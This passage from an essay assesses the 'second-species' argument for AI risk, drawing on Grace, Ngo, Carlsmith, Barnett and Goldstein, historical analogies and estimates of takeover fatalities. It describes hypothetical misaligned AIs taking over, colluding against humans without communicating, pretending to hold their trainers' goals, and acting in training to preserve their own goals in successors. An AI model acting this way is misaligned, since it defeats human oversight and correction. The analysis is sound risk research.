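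Grace has a better version of LeCun's point, based on how hard a takeover would be. She would like some good romance, and taking over the universe would probably help, but it would take so much effort and so many resources that it isn't worth considering. The same is true of almost every human goal. Taking over would presumably be easier for a superintelligent AI, but she asks whether it would be so much easier that it went from laughable to obviously the best move. The answer depends on the AI's goals and on how strong the resistance would be. Her argument also applies better to a deliberate takeover than to the forest example, where the stronger side gets its way piece by piece and with little effort.

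### Corporations

Grace also tests the general case for AI risk by replacing "AI system" with "corporation". Corporations pursue goals. Profit isn't the same as human welfare, and nobody knows how to give a corporation exactly the goals people want it to have. Large corporations can also do things that no individual can. By the same reasoning, corporations should very likely make the future bad. They do cause real problems, but few people expect them to end humanity, so either the argument is wrong or corporations differ from AIs in some relevant way. Grace suggests that the difference could be that corporations consist of humans, who can partly restrain them, or that corporations may not be smart or coherent enough to be so dangerous. She says the argument about AI then has to include whichever difference it relies on.

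Ngo had already mentioned a difference between corporations and AIs. He accepts that large corporations and institutions gain power even when most people disapprove of their goals. But because humans staff them, they remain under pressure to respect human values, and groups of AIs would not be. A company that wanted to do something monstrous would need the help of many employees, any of whom could refuse, resign or tell a journalist. This is a good answer, but the protection weakens as a corporation replaces more of its staff with AI.

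Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied more briefly on Twitter that humans can't be stacked into superintelligent corporations, and that if they could, we would need to give those corporations the right values. Chess offers some support for the first claim, since Garry Kasparov won a game against a large crowd who chose their moves together over the internet. But a corporation can design an airliner, which no individual could do, so whether people can combine into something much more capable depends on the task. Soares's reply is strongest if taking power is more like playing chess than designing an airliner. If it is more like designing an airliner, corporations are already superhuman in the relevant way, and a defender of the second-species argument has to rely on Ngo's point about staff instead.

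The parallel is also less comforting if the worry is about losing control rather than extinction. Freitas-Groff treats governments and corporations as superintelligent compared with individuals and estimates that they control between 5% and 50% of resources, with a weighted average of 20%. People have survived the rise of these organisations but have given up a good deal of control to them.

### Colonies and extinct species

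The objection about countries in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* is based partly on the survival of weaker countries. Their survival doesn't undermine the second-species argument, because permanent domination would be an existential catastrophe even without extinction. The independence of most former colonies is more relevant, because it suggests that domination doesn't last.

The historical record is mixed on both points. India became independent in 1947, after nearly two centuries of British rule. In Tasmania, violence and disease killed most of the Aboriginal population within a few decades of British settlement, although descendants of the survivors live there today. Counting the colonies that became independent also understates the losses, because in some of them, such as the United States and Australia, the people who gained power were mostly the colonists and their descendants.

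Humans probably share the blame with a changing climate for the loss of the megafauna, and on current trends about one mammal species in six could be gone within a century. Chimpanzees are endangered, with a few hundred thousand left in the wild alongside more than eight billion people. Most mammal species would still survive the century on the same projection, so human dominance doesn't generally mean extinction for other animals, though no species has ever gained independence from humans.

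*What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* makes a broader version of the objection, arguing that species and human groups with conflicting goals have often reached outcomes that were not catastrophic, so misaligned AI would most likely cooperate with humans, avoid them or ignore them. But people ignore most species, and many lose their habitat as a result, so being ignored is safe only if the stronger side doesn't want the same land or energy.

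### Why the weaker side survives

Colonised peoples had some protection when their rulers needed them. The British in India wanted taxes and trade, which require living people, while settlers in Tasmania mostly wanted land. Richards and colleagues think humans would have similar protection because AI depends on people for power stations, mines, chips and data centres. A superintelligence should therefore want to preserve us, much as we have reason to preserve the plants that produce our oxygen. They accept that this would change if the whole chain of production were automated, but they expect that to take a long time and to give people many chances to intervene. However, people need plants in general and still cut down particular forests.

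Grace (2023) asks whether humans might remain useful even to much more powerful AIs. Doubters often say that we don't trade with ants. She replies that ants could do plenty of work worth paying for, such as cleaning pipes or finding leaks. She estimates that a million ants would eat about $3 worth of sugar a day, and that for about $5 they could keep the floor of a small cafeteria clean. We don't hire them, she argues, because we can't communicate with them, but AIs will be able to communicate with us. She concedes that AIs will probably be able to do everything humans do one day, but thinks that even a creature without skills can offer to move out of the way. That trade is a poor defence against the second-species argument, though, because a group that survives by leaving whenever a stronger one tells it to is dominated.

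Colonised peoples also had the same mental abilities as their rulers. They could learn the rulers' languages, laws and technology and use them to win independence, which chimpanzees can't do with humans. They usually greatly outnumbered the officials who governed them, too. If AIs were far more intelligent than people and could copy themselves, humans would lack both advantages, and their position would be closer to the chimpanzees' than to the Indians'.

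The remaining reason AIs might spare humans is moral concern. Colonised peoples could appeal to principles that their rulers claimed to hold, and some of the rulers' own citizens took their side. AIs might care about humans too, and even a little concern could be enough to keep people alive. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, estimates that sparing humanity would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month and take up less than a billionth of the resources it could eventually use. It also estimates a chance of about 85% that AIs would have at least this much reason to spare us, whether because they cared or because someone else gave them something in return. But a small amount of concern wouldn't stop AIs from killing people if that helped them take power.

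Putting these considerations together, the notes estimate that an AI takeover would have a 25% chance of causing extinction. If it didn't, about 35% of people would die on average. The expected share of people killed is therefore

0.25 + (0.75 × 0.35) ≈ 0.51

or about half. The notes describe themselves as low-effort and very speculative, and one reader put the chance that AIs would care even slightly at no more than 10–15%. The reader's reason was that if people had managed to give AIs real concern for humans, the AIs probably wouldn't have taken over.

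Even on the more hopeful estimate, the survivors would have lost control of their future. Freitas-Groff's figures also suggest that people who ask only whether AI would kill everyone are leaving out a more likely outcome, in which humans survive but, like chimpanzees, have little control over their future. Depending on how he combines his historical comparisons, his average estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 is between 0.03% and 4%, while his average estimate of the share of humanity's resources that AI would control is between 16% and 26%. He treats these figures as a starting point for further argument, and they can't be compared directly because a share of resources isn't a probability.

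## Would AIs act as one species with shared interests?

Freitas-Groff treats all AIs as being on one side when estimating how much AI will control. The second-species argument makes the same assumption by calling AI a "species", and AI Impacts does not dispute that assumption in any of the three objections in its 2024 list.

Biologists usually define a species by ancestry and interbreeding, which can't be what Grace and Young mean. They might mean that AIs have a common origin, have common interests, can multiply, or can act together. A group can have some of these features without the others. Humans have a common origin and multiply well, but their interests often conflict and they have rarely acted together as a species.

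For the argument to work, AIs must multiply, unless one is capable enough to overpower everyone by itself. Their goals must also conflict with human goals, but AIs don't need to share interests with one another. If a hundred companies want the same valley for different reasons, the people who live there may lose it even though no two companies agree on anything. Whether AIs also have to act together depends on how they would come to dominate.

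### Rival AIs with rival owners

In one of her scenarios in which AI goes well, Grace imagines some AI systems trading shares and others making films, directing traffic, trying to win an election for the Democrats or trying to maximize Walmart's profits. Her main point is that such systems might do their jobs much as employees do, without trying to control everything that could help them succeed. They would also have little reason to help one another. If their owners keep the proceeds, as she expects, most conflicts between AIs would amount to conflicts between those owners.

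One reader of Ngo's report asked why the sides would be "us" and "the AIs" when people will enlist AIs against one another. Ngo partly accepts the premise. In *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, the podcast host Filan asked him in 2022 how much of the danger came from misaligned AI. Ngo put about half of his worry there and another quarter on failures of governance related to alignment. The last quarter was about people misusing AI or fighting wars that it sparked, dangers that don't depend on AIs having a side of their own.

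In an April 2024 entry in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, a running page of short posts, Barnett (2020) says that probably no single AI will ever be strong enough to overthrow the world's governments by surprise. He expects misaligned AIs to campaign for legal rights instead, then take jobs and trade their labour for property. He compares them to genetically engineered humans, who might be cleverer than everyone else but would presumably work within existing institutions. Since trade can benefit both sides, such AIs might even leave humans better off. Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that he also thought a sudden global takeover fairly unlikely, but not so unlikely that people could stop guarding against it.

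In the peaceful future Barnett describes, AIs could still end up with most of the property. This troubles him less than it would trouble most people, because he thinks misaligned AIs would matter morally about as much as humans do. He would be happy to give them some control of the future, as he would with human children who didn't share his values. So his disagreement with the second-species argument is partly about how bad it would be for AIs to gain control.

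### Copies

Ngo takes the word "species" seriously mainly because a trained system is easy to copy. He writes in *AGI safety from first principles* that "second species" fits better once thousands of copies of an AI are running. He asked Filan to imagine 10,000 of the best scientists and technologists thinking a thousand times faster than normal. They would do 500 years of thinking in six months, although they would find it harder than ordinary scientists to interact with the outside world.

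Ngo doesn't think that having many AIs makes people much safer than having one. If the first system is aligned, he told Filan, its copies will be too, and if it isn't, they won't be. Suppose, for example, that each of ten AIs has a 10% chance of being misaligned. If they are all copies of one system, there is a 10% chance that all ten are misaligned and a 90% chance that none is. If they are independent, the chance that all ten are misaligned falls to

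0.1^10 = 1 in 10 billion

but the chance that at least one is misaligned rises to

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

Variety among AIs protects people if the good ones can restrain a bad one, but it makes things worse if a single bad one can cause a disaster.

But even exact copies can be rivals. Two copies of the same model can argue opposite sides of a lawsuit because they work for different clients. If copies have goals of their own, whether they compete depends partly on whether each copy's goals are about itself. Two AIs that each want money for themselves will compete for it, whereas two that both want to cover the desert in solar panels can work together. Ngo's argument shows that copies would probably all be aligned or all be misaligned, but not that they would all be on the same side.

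Developers can also influence how well AIs work together. In *AGIs as collectives*, Ngo describes a possible trade-off between training individual AIs to be more intelligent and running more copies so that they learn to cooperate on a larger scale. Developers could encourage or discourage detailed communication between the copies during training. The dozens of agents that translated the classification of finite simple groups worked together because people set them up to. Such teamwork is commercially valuable, so developers have a strong reason to train for it, even though it would also make a group of misaligned AIs more dangerous.

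AIs from different companies may be more alike than their separate origins suggest. Eric Drexler, who has long argued against picturing advanced AI as a single agent, points out in *The Resource Frame* that when one team finds a useful design, other teams can adopt it immediately. He presents this as one way AI differs from anything that evolved, since species can't copy each other's designs. Bats, for example, will never get the wings that birds evolved. Such copying also means that a flaw in a popular design or training method could appear in many companies' AIs at once.

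### Whether AIs would need to unite

Ngo describes two ways misaligned AIs might take control. In one, a single AGI gains so much power from its technological breakthroughs that nobody can stop it, and other AIs might be among its victims. In the other, many AGIs gradually gain influence within the existing economy, as people give them control of companies and institutions because the AGIs do the work better than humans. No single AGI ever controls the world, but humans lose influence because they can't compete.

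The second scenario doesn't require the AIs to be united. Each company could hand over decisions to AIs just to keep up with its competitors, and the AIs could go on competing as fiercely as the companies did. Filan asked Ngo about a mild version of this future, in which the economy looks normal except that everyone pays half of their income to AI overlords. Ngo said we should still be about as afraid as gorillas should have been if someone had told them that humans would take over. Humans might have been kind to gorillas, but there was no strong reason to expect it.

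However, if the profits in the second scenario go to human owners who still make the important decisions, a few humans dominate the rest. That may be terrible, but it isn't what the second-species argument predicts. For its prediction to come true, AIs would have to hold the power themselves, or their owners would have to approve whatever the AIs proposed because the owners could no longer judge the proposals. Ngo's version also includes a point after which society couldn't recover if many of its AIs stopped obeying at about the same time. They could do this without agreeing to it in advance, since similar training could lead them to fail in similar ways.

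A defender of the second-species argument can add that humans displaced chimpanzees while fighting one another. Farmers, loggers and rival armies never united against them. This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks disunity among AIs is enough to keep humans safe. But the comparison is imperfect, because people can have AIs work for them and can offer one group of AIs a deal against another, and chimpanzees could do neither with humans.

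Such deals have a mixed record among humans. The people of Tlaxcala, in Mexico, allied with a small Spanish force against their Aztec enemies and supplied many of the soldiers who took the Aztec capital in 1521. They won privileges that other peoples didn't get, but spent the next three centuries under Spanish rule. Rivalries among the strong don't always protect the weak, either. In 1900, eight powers including Britain, Germany, Russia and Japan sent troops to China to put down the Boxer uprising, even though Russia would fight Japan and Britain would fight Germany within 14 years.

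*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that superintelligent AIs with different goals could ally against humans without communicating. Two criminals who know each other well enough can give the police the same alibi without agreeing on one beforehand, because each can guess what the other will say. Superintelligent AIs could predict one another far better than the criminals can. The alliance would exclude humans because they can't predict the AIs, and the AIs can't predict every human well enough either.

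This shows how AIs with different goals might cooperate, but not that they would gain more from working together against humans than from working with humans. An AI that expected a poor share of the gains could warn people about the others in exchange for a reward, but it would have to believe that people would deliver the reward and that it would be worth more than its share. The alibi argument also assumes that AIs understand one another extremely well, so it has little bearing on the earlier period when AIs are only somewhat more capable than people and people can still take precautions.

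In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein uses a standard model from the study of war to ask when humans and AIs would fail to reach a bargain. Fighting destroys resources, so both sides would usually prefer some division of them to a war, but they may not reach one if they disagree about who would win or can't trust each other to keep a promise. Suppose each side would lose 10% of everything at stake by fighting, whoever wins. AIs that think they have a 70% chance of winning will refuse any deal that gives them less than 60%. Humans who think the AIs have only a 40% chance won't offer more than 50%, so there is no deal that both will accept.

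Goldstein thinks both kinds of failure are especially likely between humans and AIs, partly because AI capabilities are hard to measure and AI systems are hard to interpret. If he is right, the main conflict could be between humans and AIs even if AIs have no loyalty to one another, because bargains between humans and AIs would fail more often. But AIs from rival developers might also find it hard to measure one another's capabilities and to trust one another. The model gives a reason to expect unity among AIs only if they understand one another better than humans understand them, which is most plausible for copies of the same AI.

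### Humans build AIs

Chimpanzees didn't design, train or own humans. Carlsmith grants that this difference is important. It also came up in the comments on *Are We Their Chimps?*, a LessWrong post arguing that a superintelligence would identify with humans as its precursors and therefore protect them. One commenter replied that chimpanzees don't have many rights. Another said that the analogy isn't close anyway, because people will build superintelligence, and that there is little reason to expect its psychology to resemble ours. The difference therefore weakens some hopes based on the chimpanzee analogy as well as some fears.

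The main hope is that people can give AIs goals that don't conflict with human goals. Grace thinks this may be easier than it once looked. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that leaving a single ingredient, such as boredom, out of a description of human values could ruin the future. Grace replies that human faces are "fragile" in the same sense, since a face without a nose looks badly wrong. Yet AI systems that learn from photographs almost never leave out the nose. If AI learns human values as well as it has learned faces, the remaining errors may be small. She makes an exception for a system that understands its situation and only pretends to have the goals its trainers want, because its real goals could be almost anything.

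Barnett is more confident. He spent dozens of hours testing GPT-4, a leading model at the time, and judged it more ethical and law-abiding than a large fraction of humans. He also thinks judging an action is usually easier than coming up with it, so people could train an AI slightly cleverer than themselves, use it to help train a cleverer one, and so on. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected that researchers had already tested passing supervision up a chain of models like this. He said it helped with chess puzzles but not with the task closest to training a chatbot to behave well. He thought it might work if every model in the chain reasoned carefully about what people would want if they knew more, but he didn't think GPT-4 did this.

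Developers also select AIs for doing useful tasks, whereas evolution selected animals for surviving and reproducing. Drexler concludes that current systems apply their intelligence when someone gives them a task or a role, and don't need goals of their own to do so. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had warned that natural selection would favour AIs that put their own survival first. *The Selfish Machine* replies that, because intelligent people plan how AIs develop, even a ruthless market wouldn't necessarily favour selfish ones. Domestic animals are a better comparison than chimpanzees here, since people chose which animals to breed, although people have never tried to domesticate an animal cleverer than themselves. *The Selfish Machine* also accepts that AIs could pose a grave danger if they "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision.

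Ngo answers that people create AIs by running a training process that produces a system they don't fully understand, which is unlike designing an aeroplane. When Filan asked why anyone would build something so potentially dangerous, Ngo said that some developers wouldn't believe the arguments and others would worry about a rival company or country getting there first. But he sees one advantage in training AIs for particular kinds of work. Evolution made humans good at expanding into new areas, gathering resources and fighting, but not especially good at mathematics or economics. With luck, AIs will surpass us at useful research before they surpass us at seeking power, and people can use that research to make later AIs safer.

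The economist Robin Hanson thinks people exaggerate how different AIs will be from humans and underestimate how different future humans will be from us. As Carlsmith explains in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, Hanson argues that it makes sense to fear future AIs more than future humans only if AIs are more likely to kill everyone, overthrow governments or steal, or to have values that would make the future worthless. Hanson thinks neither is true, so he considers the extra fear of AIs mere partiality towards our own group. But resembling humans isn't very reassuring here, because humans took over from other species.

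### Do today's models favour other AIs?

In *AI–AI bias* (2025), Laurito and colleagues tested whether language models prefer things that other language models have described. They asked models to choose between pairs of consumer products, academic papers or films, with one item in each pair described by a person and the other by a language model. The models consistently tended to choose the item with the AI-written description. Human research assistants given similar choices sometimes leaned the same way, but less strongly, so the quality of the descriptions probably doesn't fully explain the models' preference.

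This result is weak evidence that AIs share interests. A model can prefer a familiar style regardless of who wrote the text, and it would presumably favour a human seller just as much if the seller used AI to write the advertisement. The result is more relevant to Ngo's economic scenario. If AIs come to make many of the world's choices about what to buy, whom to hire and which research to fund, people who write for themselves could lose out without any AI trying to help another.

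A model might also favour its own successors. If it realised during training that its behaviour would shape later versions, it might act in whatever way it expected to preserve its current goals, including any it believed its developers wanted.

A model that did this for its developers' sake wouldn't be siding with other AIs against humans, because it would believe it was serving people. Its concern for its own successors also wouldn't be much evidence of how it would treat an AI from another company. But if it misunderstood what its developers wanted, it could pass that misunderstanding on to later versions, which would then share a goal nobody had chosen for them.
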